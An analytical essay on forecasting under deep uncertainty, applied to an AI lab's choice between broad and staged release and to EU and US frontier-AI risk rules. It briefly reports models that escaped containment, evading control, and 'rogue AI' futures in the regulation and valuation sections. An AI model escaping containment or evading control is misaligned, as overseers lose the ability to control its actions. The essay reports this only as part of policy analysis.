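| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The work looks good with the higher value and bad with the lower one, although its effects on the probabilities are the same.

### Are the ranges too wide?

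DiGiovanni calls his inputs wild guesses. He lets the value of a future run by benevolent humans range from 0.2 to 2, and the value of a rogue AI future from 0 to 1. To support these ranges, he offers brief scenarios and open questions, such as whether humans would be less cooperative than AI systems or more stubborn about philosophical mistakes.

The result doesn't require a value as low as 0.2, which many people would reject because it makes a future run by benevolent humans less than a third as good as one run by rogue AI. With the other inputs fixed, the total is positive only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue AI future. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, while most of the rest goes to futures valued at zero. A forecaster who narrowed the range to between 1 and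 2 would still have no verdict.

The value of the rogue AI future matters more. If it is zero, the total is positive for every value of the benevolent future from 0.2 to 2. Someone confident that rogue AI would create almost nothing of value could call the work good, provided they also trusted the changes in probability. DiGiovanni doesn't trust them, and his ranges allow that the work might raise the chance of a rogue AI future by 0.010 instead of lowering it by 0.020.

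He also lets the inputs vary separately, which may exaggerate the disagreement because separate ranges leave out how the quantities are related, as they did for the two release options whose security risks overlapped. Suppose a forecaster had no idea how good either future would be, but thought the benevolent one would be three times as good as the rogue one. With the probability changes in the table, the total would then be positive whenever the rogue future was worth more than 0.02.

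The calculation shows that a verdict can depend on guesses with very little evidence behind them, but not that a reasonable forecaster must accept the whole of each range. To argue that they must, DiGiovanni relies on how coarse the hypotheses are and how hard it is to say anything about the catch-all.

### Why unknown effects might not cancel

If effects nobody has thought of are as likely to favour one option as another, a forecaster can ignore them. DiGiovanni thinks this symmetry breaks as soon as someone discovers a new effect. Suppose a lab assumes that unknown effects favour neither broad release nor withholding, then realises that officials in many countries who rely on the same model may all make the same mistake at once. The lab should now wonder whether it has missed other harms of this kind, or whether this was the last serious one. These two considerations are very unlikely to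 balance exactly, and the lab has no obvious way to weigh them.

A forecaster with a single probability function can't expect discovering new effects to raise or lower their estimate on average. But this is true whatever their estimate is, so it gives them no reason to assume that the net effect of the undiscovered ones is zero.

The effects people have thought of may also be a biased sample. Ideas reach forecasters through their interests, their friends, what they read and the views of their field's founders. Suppose a lab lists ten effects of a release, seven good and three bad. If it was equally likely to notice good and bad effects, it might guess that about 70% of the effects it missed are good too. If it was three times as likely to notice a good effect as a bad one, it might estimate that only about 44% of all the effects are good. If it was three times as likely to notice a bad one,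 the estimate would be about 88%. The lab could average over these possibilities, but it would need to know how likely each bias is. DiGiovanni thinks that assuming the biases cancel is as arbitrary as assuming the effects themselves cancel.

He supports this with cases where a new consideration reversed a judgement. Campaigners for animal welfare once thought that persuading people to eat less beef was clearly good, then realised that people might eat more chicken instead, which would mean farming many more animals. Early warnings about the dangers of AI may have encouraged people to found AI companies.

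In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that people had known about both problems for years, and so had misjudged risks they were aware of. The commenter recalled reading about the first in a 2007 post, and the second kind of risk had a name by 2011. The commenter also thought the field had made fewer surprising discoveries since 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people had known of these risks only in outline, which is arguably why they gave them too little weight. That may be so, but if knowing about a risk in outline counts as unawareness, almost any bad forecast becomes evidence for his view.

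### Applying the argument to a release

DiGiovanni's essays don't discuss whether a company should release a model, so the application to the lab here goes beyond what he argues.

G, the claim that institutions adapt faster than harms grow, is a coarse hypothesis. Institutions might adapt through open courts and legislatures, or by giving a few agencies permanent and unchecked power. Suppose a broad release is worth 14 units if G is true in the first way and −6 if it is true in the second. The lab's original figure of 10 units would then be correct only if the first way accounted for 80% of the probability of G. If the first way's share could be anything from 40% to 90%, the expected value of release when G is true ranges from 2 to 12 units.

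Even if the lab knew that the probability of G was 0.7, the expected value of release would now range from −1.6 to 5.4, whereas before it was exactly 4. The survey of how quickly banks and hospitals repair flaws wouldn't help much, since it is evidence that institutions will adapt but gives little evidence about who will hold power afterwards.

The catch-all adds another term, c, which is the expected difference that all the unlisted effects make between release and withholding. The expected value of release is then 20p − 10 + c, where p is the probability of G. If c could be anywhere from −15 to 15, the lab would have no verdict even if it were certain that G was true. An undiscovered danger that is equally likely and equally bad under both options adds nothing to c.

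The existence of unknown effects does not by itself favour caution, because withholding a model also has effects that nobody has thought of. A lab that treats unknown effects as a reason for delay is assuming that most of them are bad consequences of releasing, though it would also be making an assumption if it treated them as cancelling out.

### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of cluelessness, judged by Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. The judges gave first prize to Elliott Thornley but didn't award a further prize of up to $50,000. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges' minds had "not been significantly changed". The panel was always going to be hard to persuade, because it included the argument's author, DiGiovanni.

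One entrant recommends acting as if we had precise credences, because unawareness affects every decision. We can't measure what lies outside our models, so we can't prove that we are less unaware when deciding whether to eat a sandwich than when planning for the distant future, but people still decide to eat sandwiches. People also often judge well without being able to explain how, as when mathematicians correctly guess that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it.

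DiGiovanni replies that unawareness matters when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The entrant answers that nobody has checked every way of filling in the details of a sandwich either. That is a fair point about proof, but people have eaten lunch billions of times and mathematicians eventually learn whether many of their guesses were right, while nobody has a similar record for effects that last centuries. The entrant's stronger argument is that forecasting difficulty is a matter of degree. Political forecasters cope with events they hadn't imagined, and it isn't clear how far ahead they should stop giving single numbers.

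The same entrant imagines two piles of objects that we can't see, and says it is reasonable to expect neither to be heavier. If someone shows us a pebble from the left pile, we should lean slightly towards that pile being heavier, since a random object is more likely to come from the bigger pile. A commenter objected that the pebble is strong evidence compared with the little we knew before. A better test would be whether a breeze that blows a little dust from one pile to the other would decide the matter if we already had several conflicting reasons to think each pile heavier.

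The piles are also a poor model for a release because our evidence about them is symmetric, as it is in the choice about the old lady. A lab choosing between releasing and withholding a model doesn't have symmetric evidence.

DiGiovanni's example is an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which nearly 34,000 people have signed. If someone can't say whether a pause would reduce existential risk, he thinks that news of 6,000 more signatures shouldn't settle it. The entrant feels that they would have learned something from the news. Both could be right, because every probability function in a representor can become more favourable to a pause while a pause still reduces expected risk on some functions and increases it on others.

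Another entrant would choose starting probabilities that make decisions possible. Suppose a box holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and someone examines 99 of them and finds that all are red. If they began by treating every colouring of the 100 balls as equally likely, they should still give the last ball a 50% chance of being red. If they began by favouring simple patterns, that chance is over 99%. The entrant thinks the person may start by favouring simple patterns because only that choice lets them learn from what they see.

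For impartial decisions, the entrant suggests starting from the assumption that two actions usually differ in value by no more than about the range of one person's welfare. Speculative arguments about vast effects would then barely change the estimate, while solid evidence about lives saved still would. This policy is workable for a donor but suits frontier releases badly, because millions of people may use a new model within weeks. DiGiovanni would also object that an assumption being useful is no reason to think it leads to choices with better consequences.

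### Slightly better than chance

Gregory Lewis thinks fragile guesses are still worth acting on, as long as intuitions about the long run are at least slightly better than chance. Suppose the lab's forecasters have a hunch that G is true, and such hunches occur 51% of the time when the claim is true and 49% when it is false. The hunch would move a credence range of 0.3 to 0.7 to about 0.31 to 0.71, so release and withholding would both still be permissible.

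DiGiovanni's main reply is that we don't know whether the hunch is better than chance. It may reflect optimism about technology or loyalty to an employer, and it is unclear how to weigh these influences against any insight it contains. Suppose the chance of having the hunch if G is true could be anything from 45% to 55%, and the chance of having it if G is false is 100% minus that figure. Updating on the hunch would then widen the range to about 0.26 to 0.74.

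The reply is less convincing for questions similar to ones people have forecast successfully, such as how a rival will respond to the next launch.

### Weighing the functions

Magnus Vinding shared second prize for an essay that rejects maximality's strict division between better and undecided. He proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. In his simplest measure, an option whose range of expected values includes zero gets the score

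(highest value + lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

when compared with doing nothing. The lab's broad release, with the one-unit bonus, ranges from −3 to 5, so it scores 2/8, or 0.25. An act that might do a million units of good, and at worst a thousandth of a unit of harm, scores almost 1, while maximality gives no verdict on it.

Under this measure, uncertainty about the long run also weakens an argument gradually. If a staged release would do 2 units of good soon, and its later effects could add or subtract up to 100 units, it scores 2/100, or 0.02. Under maximality, the argument for the release fails completely as soon as the possible later harm exceeds 2 units.

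DiGiovanni has some sympathy with this criticism of maximality, but sees no reason to think that the top of the range is further from zero than the bottom once we take unawareness into account. The example's symmetrical range of 100 units either way is as hard to justify as a single number. Another reader objected that belonging to a representor means only that a function is compatible with the evidence, and that the size of the gap between its verdict and the others is no reason to give it more or less weight.

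A judge identified a more technical problem with the version of the measure that compares two options by the midpoints of their ranges. Suppose the representor's four extreme functions give the following expected values.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background effect | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
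| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A looks better at first, but B looks better once we include a background effect that happens either way. Vinding replies that this may be reasonable if we judge options by their whole ranges. But then uncertainty about a distant war that a lab's decision can't influence could reverse the lab's ranking of two releases. Other graded rules might avoid this, and Vinding doesn't claim to have found the best one.

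### Leaving it to someone better informed

If a lab knows that it is missing important considerations, it seems natural to look for them. The lab could save money, do research and leave the decision to people who will know more. One contributor to the forum discussion found it strange that learning would help with almost every other goal but not with this one.

DiGiovanni accepts that better-informed successors might find better options. But deciding to wait also has side effects, which we have to judge with what we know now. Others might copy the delay and miss an opportunity that won't return, or research done in the meantime might draw attention to the wrong ideas. These worries seem strained when waiting means a week of reading, but they are more serious for a lab that would have to hold back a model for a year, during which rivals could catch up and defenders would go without it.

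Some philosophers make a stronger version of this objection, based on principles that require people to defer to their better-informed selves. Imprecise credences can violate these principles. For example, the forecaster wanted the coin ticket despite knowing that either report would leave them undecided. DiGiovanni answers that these principles don't show which option has better expected consequences on our present evidence, so they can't provide the missing reason to choose it. This reply defends his normative premise but doesn't resolve the conflict between imprecise credences and deference.

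### Setting some effects aside

Perhaps a person who can't weigh some effects should decide based on the others. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formal theory. Its main example is Mogensen's choice between a malaria charity and Make-A-Wish. The invented values below are for a child who might get malaria, a child who might get a wish, and future people, whose welfare depends on whether resources run out.

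| Gift | Malaria child | Wish child | Future if resources run out | Future if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor gives to Make-A-Wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3. If they give to the malaria charity, suppose the chance could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. (The paper's own range starts at 0.3, but then the malaria gift could never be better for future people, so there would be no reason to set them aside.) The expected value of the Make-A-Wish gift is 6, while that of the malaria gift ranges from −60 to 30, so the donor can't tell which is better overall. For future people alone, the Make-A-Wish gift is worth 5 and the malaria gift anything from −70 to 20. Because the donor can't tell which gift is better for future people either, bracketing sets their interests aside. For everyone else,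 the malaria gift is worth 10 and the Make-A-Wish gift 1, so bracketing favors the malaria charity.

A simple version of the theory, bottom-up bracketing, considers beneficiaries one at a time and ignores anyone for whom the comparison is unclear. It can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose a coin has a completely unknown bias. Option A gives Ann 1 unit whatever happens, and 10 units to Ben if the coin lands heads or to Cara if it lands tails. Option B gives Ann nothing, and 20 units to Cara on heads or to Ben on tails. B does 20 units of good either way, and A does only 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cara, so the rule ignores them both and recommends A because it is better for Ann.

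Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which relies on the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. In this case B is better for the three people together, so the rule favors B. When the results for the largest groups conflict, the rule gives no verdict.

Top-down bracketing can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because it sets aside different people in each comparison. Someone with these preferences might pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the option they started with. To prevent this, the theory first rules out any plan that would require choosing an option that is worse for everyone counted together than an available alternative, then applies bracketing to the remaining plans.

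DiGiovanni co-wrote the paper, but he expresses doubts about bracketing in his essays. There are many ways to divide up the effects of an action, and they can support different choices. A donor could consider only the children whom bed nets save, or only one possible future full of happy people that the gift makes slightly less likely. Without a reason to prefer one division, bracketing gives little guidance. He also still cares about the people whose interests he can't compare, and doubts that a conclusion reached by ignoring them has much moral force.

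The theory would help the lab less than it helps the donor. Bracketing tends to favour near-term effects, because those are usually easier to compare. But many near-term effects of a broad release are unclear too, since the same model helps hospitals to find flaws and criminals to exploit them. Even if the lab set the distant future aside, it might not be able to say whether hospital patients would be better off. The case for a staged release is stronger if limiting access to vetted partners would clearly help their customers without helping attackers much. The lab would still have to consider people outside the scheme whose systems stay unprotected.

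### Harm within ten years

A regulator with a legal duty to prevent serious harm within a decade has a much narrower aim than an impartial altruist. It doesn't have to decide whether a future run by humans would be better than one run by AI systems, or estimate how a release would affect people in 2300. It can draw on incident reports and test some of its forecasts within a year or two. Effects that nobody has thought of could still occur, but those that take more than ten years to appear fall outside its duty.

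DiGiovanni's argument leaves open whether ten years is short enough for such a regulator to avoid being clueless. He thinks the number of unfamiliar ways events could unfold matters more than the number of years. He suggests that if AI greatly accelerates technological change, we may know as little about the next decade as people in 1900 knew about the following century. A regulator that takes this possibility seriously could focus on particular harms that it at least understands how to trace to their causes, such as attacks that close hospitals.

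Ordinary uncertainty would remain. If the probability that hospitals repair their systems in time is still 0.3 to 0.7, a narrower aim won't settle whether the regulator should allow a release. And the legislature must decide how much the later effects matter when it decides whether the regulator should look only ten years ahead.

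## What do labs and regulators ask forecasters to report?

The European Union and California have rules in force for frontier developers, and the US Congress is working on a bill. All three focus on severe harm that investigators could trace to a model. They require safety plans and incident reports, and the EU's rules also call for estimates of risk, but none requires a forecast of a release's effects on society over decades.

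### Estimates under the EU Code

The most detailed instructions are in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter, which applies to the most advanced models.

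Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk" that they identify. They may express each estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats". A company can therefore use words alone, calling a risk "moderate", or describing its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". Readers then have to guess at the numbers, much as Kennedy did with "a fair chance".

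Another of the chapter's examples combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Ranges in a risk matrix usually mark the edges of a category, not the spread of a forecaster's imprecise credence. A forecaster with a single estimate of 3% and one whose probabilities run from 1% to 5% would both choose the "1–5%" box, and the regulator couldn't tell them apart.

Separate ranges for probability and damage also hide how the two are related. Suppose one causal model gives a 5% chance of an attack that does €1 billion of damage, and another gives a 1% chance of an attack that does €10 billion. Expected damage is €50 million under the first model and €100 million under the second. The matrix would show 1–5% and €1–10 billion, so a regulator could conclude only that expected damage lies between €10 million and €500 million.

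The chapter also requires companies to sort their models into risk tiers, defined mainly by what the models can do, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and companies must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. However, a time range such as "6 to 18 months" is hard to score unless the company also gives the probability that the date will fall inside it.

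These forecasts are useful because the company will often know within a year or two whether it was right. The company is also forecasting its own behaviour. It decides what to train and helps decide where the tiers lie, so it has some power to make its forecast come true.

### Pooling forecasts between companies

The Code lets companies take into account forecasts and surveys that they produce together. This could help a company that has thought less about a risk than its rivals, but a regulator would need to know what the pooled figure measures. Suppose three companies estimate their own chances of reaching a new tier within a year at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, but the probability that at least one of them will reach it is at least 0.8, and 0.92 if their progress is independent. If the regulator saw only the average, the tier would look much further away than it is.

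Pooling could have an indirect effect of its own. A company that learns that its rivals expect to be faster might speed up.

The signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. In July 2026 the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk clauses", which cover cases where a company might change its approach to safety because competitors are deploying capable but possibly unsafe models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. It also set strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026).

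These clauses bring competition into safety planning by considering how a rival's release changes the case for a lab's own. But a lab deciding whether to go first needs to know how its release will change the rival's behaviour, which the clauses don't cover. They can also obscure a rise in total risk. If five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and treat the others' contributions as given, every company can call its own addition small while the overall risk rises by five points.

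### When is a risk acceptable?

Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The margin must account for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been.

A margin can work much like a cautious rule for imprecise credences. Suppose a company accepts at most a 5% chance of some serious harm, and its probabilities range from 2% to 6%. The midpoint, 4%, is within the limit. Adding a margin of two percentage points gives 6%, the company's upper probability, which is over the limit. But the Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, and since the tiers can be based entirely on capabilities, a company may never make this calculation.

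The test also compares a model with a fixed standard rather than comparing the available options. This prevents a company from making a dangerous release acceptable by listing an even worse alternative, but it also means that no one has to estimate the harm that withholding the model might do. The chapter includes staged access as one way to reduce risk, so a company could justify a staged release without asking whether a broad one would have done more good.

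Before launch, companies must report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for proceeding would no longer hold. This requirement would help with long-run forecasts. If a justification assumed that hospitals would repair serious flaws within three months, for example, the regulator could check whether they did.

### Sudden harm and slow harm

The main federal proposal in the United States is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July after drafting it with Democrat Lori Trahan. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack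 or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The EU's chapter is broader. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Signatories must then look for other risks, using a list of examples that includes harm to democratic processes, threats to economic security and concentration of power. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Speed can contribute to a systemic risk but isn't required, so the chapter doesn't exclude slow harm.

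The table applies the two definitions to four invented effects of a release.

| Effect | EU Code | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| One cyberattack closes hospitals and injures 200 people | Covered | Covered |
| Automation puts a tenth of office workers out of work over five years | Possibly, as a threat to economic security | Not covered |
| A few agencies gain permanent, unchecked power | Possibly, as concentration of power | Not covered |
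| A rival rushes out its next model with less testing | Not among the listed examples | Only if this foreseeably contributes to a catastrophe |

The Act's single-incident requirement matters even for cyberattacks. A thousand separate attacks that each did $2 million of damage would cost $2 billion in total, but none would come near the threshold. The Act also excludes losses in share value from its definition of property, so a stock market crash wouldn't count, however large.

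California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar focus. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft behind the federal bill largely matched state laws in defining catastrophic risk, which covers certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, but not to put a probability on the harm. This is typical. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, finds that four measures recur in US and foreign rules: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Risk assessment here means identifying a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, not forecasting their effects.

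There are good reasons for a narrow definition. A court can establish whether an attack injured 50 people, but would struggle to establish whether a release weakened democracy. The June draft included penalties of up to $1 million a day, and it would be hard to justify imposing them on a company for a forecast about 2060 that officials disagreed with.

### Benefits that outweigh risks

The FRONTIER Act would go further than SB 53 by having independent organisations assess whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. The assessment must consider "the probability and magnitude" of both the risk and the benefits. This resembles an expected-value test, though the definition doesn't require anyone to state a number.

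The Act also gives no rule for handling conflicting probabilities. Suppose a model's benefits are worth 3 units and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the model has an expected net benefit of 2 units. If it is 5%, the model has an expected net harm of 2 units. An assessor whose range runs from 1% to 5% can't say whether the benefits outweigh the risk. The Act refers to mitigation adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risks, which suggests that doubt should count against the developer. Another assessor might use the midpoint, 3%, and find that the benefits exactly equal the expected harm. Assessors must submit their methods to the Commerce Department for approval, so officials could settle this when they write the detailed rules.

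The two sides of the comparison also cover different things. A catastrophic risk has to involve a single incident of a listed kind, but the definition puts no such limit on benefits. Suppose a release would do 4 units of good by gradually speeding up research and 5 units of harm by gradually weakening institutions, with an expected loss of 1 unit from catastrophes. The total is 2 units of net harm, but the Act's test leaves out the gradual harm and gives 3 units of net benefit. An assessor could correct for this by subtracting gradual harm from the benefits, but the definition doesn't require it.

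Congress has not passed the bill. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would widen incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people, and undergo audits of it.

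That last change bears on one of the indirect effects at issue here, how developers build later systems. Disclosure would tell forecasters how much of the work AI does at each company, but they would still have to judge whether a given release had sped up that work and whether the speedup was good or bad.

### What labs and governments look at now

Companies' own frameworks also use capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sorted them into "High" and "Critical" levels. These levels describe what a model can do and don't correspond to probabilities of harm. The tracked categories didn't include jobs or the health of institutions. A marginal-risk clause addressed competition by allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system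 without comparable ones. A company may also be more cautious than its framework requires, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview.

The US government has acted on individual models without publishing forecasts of this kind. In June, it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and officials can apply them without estimating how a release would change institutions. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to release it. The decision makes it harder for outsiders, including LEAP's panellists, to forecast whether a particular model will face restrictions.

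Since then, US and European officials have concentrated on incidents. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told AI companies to report them (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model escaped containment, and about what they changed in their risk assessments and security afterwards.

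Incident reports describe the past, but they are some of the best evidence forecasters could get. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if it caused no deaths or damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Reports of smaller events would still help forecasters. Records of a hundred minor incidents, including how quickly each company fixed the cause, would provide the past cases that forecasts of institutional adaptation now lack. The AI Office's question about what the companies changed is especially useful because the answers would be evidence of how institutions respond.

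### The comparison nobody has to make

According to the second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, AI's effects on society result partly from "how different actors respond", and institutions' responses make those effects hard to predict (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). The report also finds that experts disagree about whether new jobs will offset those that AI replaces.

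The EU Code comes closest of these rules to covering such responses. Companies have to develop scenarios for each systemic risk and model the pathways by which it could occur, which could include a rival's launch or a slow regulator. But the chapter's examples of trends to forecast are algorithmic efficiency and the use of computing power, data and energy. The regular reviews of each company's framework, held at least once a year, look ahead only 12 months.

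None of these rules requires a lab to compare its release options. A lab could rate both a broad and a staged release as "moderate" risk without saying which was riskier. Even a precise probability of a cyberattack under each option would leave out how institutions might change over the following decades.

In November the EU AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office, discussed what its first work on "socio-technical risks", cyberattacks and loss of control should cover. If that work includes how competitors and public bodies respond to releases, the AI Office could ask companies to forecast those responses under each release option, starting with forecasts that will resolve within a year or two.

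## How should a forecaster report a range?

Suppose the AI Office asked a lab to forecast the effects of each of its release options. The lab's forecasters have three causal models of how a serious cyberattack on hospitals might happen within two years, and they have no good reason to choose one. In the first, hospitals install security fixes within a month. In the second, they take much longer. In the third, hospitals are also slow, and rivals soon build similar AI models with weaker safeguards. The table gives an invented probability of the attack for each case.

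| Causal model | Broad release | Staged release | Reduction from staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast repair | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Slow repair | 7% | 5.5% | 1.5 points |
| Fast copying | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

### Why overlapping ranges mislead

If the forecasters report only the ranges, they will write 4 to 12% for broad release and 3 to 10% for staged release. As in the earlier example of security breaches, the ranges overlap, so readers can't tell from them that staged release is safer under all three models.

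A regulator who saw only the ranges could compare figures that come from different models. Broad release looks 6 percentage points safer if its 4% is compared with 10% for staged release, and 9 points more dangerous if its 12% is compared with 3% for staged release. Both comparisons assume that hospitals repair their systems quickly under one option and slowly under the other, which none of the models predicts.

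The forecasters should therefore subtract within each model first and then report the range of the differences. They would report that staging lowers the chance of an attack by 1 to 2 percentage points. This range is much narrower than the other two because the models differ mainly in their estimates of how dangerous the next two years will be, and the lab's choice has little effect on that danger.

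Subtracting can also reveal a disagreement that the ranges don't show. Suppose the fast-repair model gave staged release 5% instead of 3%, because hospitals outside the scheme would lack good tools. The range for staged release would then be 5 to 10%, and the reduction would range from −1 to 2 points. The forecasters could no longer say whether staging would make an attack more or less likely.

The regulator needs the original figures as well as the difference, since rules like the EU Code's compare a risk with a fixed standard.

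### One forecast in five formats

Forecasters could report the same three models in several ways. The single estimates below give each model equal weight, and the last row uses US intelligence agencies' terms for probabilities.

| Format | Broad release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate with resilience | 7.7%, likely to move about 3 points | 6.2%, likely to move about 2.5 points |
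| Full distribution | One third each on 4%, 7% and 12% | One third each on 3%, 5.5% and 10% |
| Lower and upper probability | 4 to 12% | 3 to 10% |
| Named models | 4%, 7%, 12% | 3%, 5.5%, 10% |
| Verbal scale | "Remote" to "very unlikely" | "Remote" to "very unlikely" |

Gregory Lewis proposes the first format in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. He thinks most credences that seem imprecise are actually fragile. A forecaster gives an exact best guess and says how far they expect more work to move it. For example, they might put the chance of a famine declaration in South Sudan this year at 12% and expect five more hours of work to move that by 6 points. Like Carl Shulman, Lewis objects to rounding the 12% to 10% because the error carries into every later calculation.

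The movements in the table assume that further study would show which model is right. The estimate for broad release would then move from 7.7% to 4%, 7% or 12%, an average change of about 3 points. The estimated reduction from staging would move from 1.5 points to 1, 1.5 or 2, an average change of 0.3 points. A regulator who saw both figures would know that from more research they would learn a lot about the level of risk but little about which option was safer.

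A resilience statement has to be consistent with the estimate it accompanies. If a forecaster expects their credence either to double or to halve, they should consider halving twice as likely as doubling. If they consider it less likely than that, their current estimate is too low. A forecaster at 97% also can't expect large changes very often. If further work would either confirm the claim or lower their credence to 50%, the chance of it falling to 50% must be 6%.

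Lewis points out that forecasters can check these statements by doing the extra work and comparing how far they moved with how far they expected to. But a forecaster may expect no movement either because they have tossed the coin a thousand times or because no evidence about 2100 will arrive before the decision, so they should name the evidence or amount of thought they have in mind. Readers also don't learn from these statements which assumptions drive the estimate, and a forecaster whose credence really is a set needs some other reason for choosing the single number.

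Full distributions work best for quantities, such as the number of months before a rival catches up. They show the extremes, which may matter most to a regulator. For a yes-or-no event, they average to a single estimate, as with the bent coin, so their main advantage is showing readers the weights. Those weights can seem better supported than they are. If the forecasters split fast copying into two similar versions and again weighted every model equally, the estimate for broad release would rise from 7.7% to 8.75% without any new evidence.

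A forecaster who reports lower and upper probabilities doesn't need the weights. This is the most direct way to report an imprecise credence, but it leaves out which figure for one option goes with which figure for the other, and the assumptions behind each end of the range.

If a forecaster names the model behind each figure in a range, a regulator who knows how quickly hospitals install fixes can see which figures to doubt. This makes the report longer, and the regulator still has to decide how seriously to take each model. A short list of models may also look complete when they all share a mistake. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), warns that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from competing or incomplete theories, and that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in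 it. It suggests that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. A lab could ask its forecasters to do the same when they choose their models.

### Words on a scale

The guidance note for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives the panel's report writers two scales. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities: "likely" means 66 to 100%, "very likely" 90 to 100% and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%. Confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and sum up how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, rather than a probability.

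Two of the note's rules suit forecasts of AI's long-run effects. First, authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. This rule reflects the distinction between indifference and indecision. Second, if poorly understood processes could make an effect either positive or negative, authors should not assign a confidence level but should describe the evidence or conditions for each direction. A lab that followed this second rule in a forecast for 2100 would give its reasons on both sides instead of reporting a number near zero.

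Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an exact range or a full distribution to likelihood terms when there is enough information. *Confident, likely, or both*, a later study of IPCC reports, notes criticism that report authors applied the confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently and that the differences between the two scales remain unclear.

US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), a directive known as ICD 203 that divides probabilities into seven bands. These include "remote" (1 to 5%), "very unlikely" (5 to 20%), "unlikely" (20 to 45%), "roughly even chance" (45 to 55%) and "likely" (55 to 80%). The familiar words give busy readers a rough idea of the risk, but they are too coarse for the lab's decision. In every model, the two release options fall into the same band, so readers can't see the benefit of staging. The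 lab's range of 0.3 to 0.7 for G has the opposite problem because it spans three bands.

The directive lets analysts add a level of confidence in a judgement, but forbids them to put it in the same sentence as a likelihood, because agencies had found that readers confused the two. A critique from the US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024), written in 2019, concludes that the separation didn't end the confusion, partly because agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant. It calls one invented example nonsensical, a "low confidence" judgement that a country "almost certainly" will invade its neighbour tomorrow. The example makes little sense in terms of resilience, because a probability close to 100% leaves little room for further evidence to change it.

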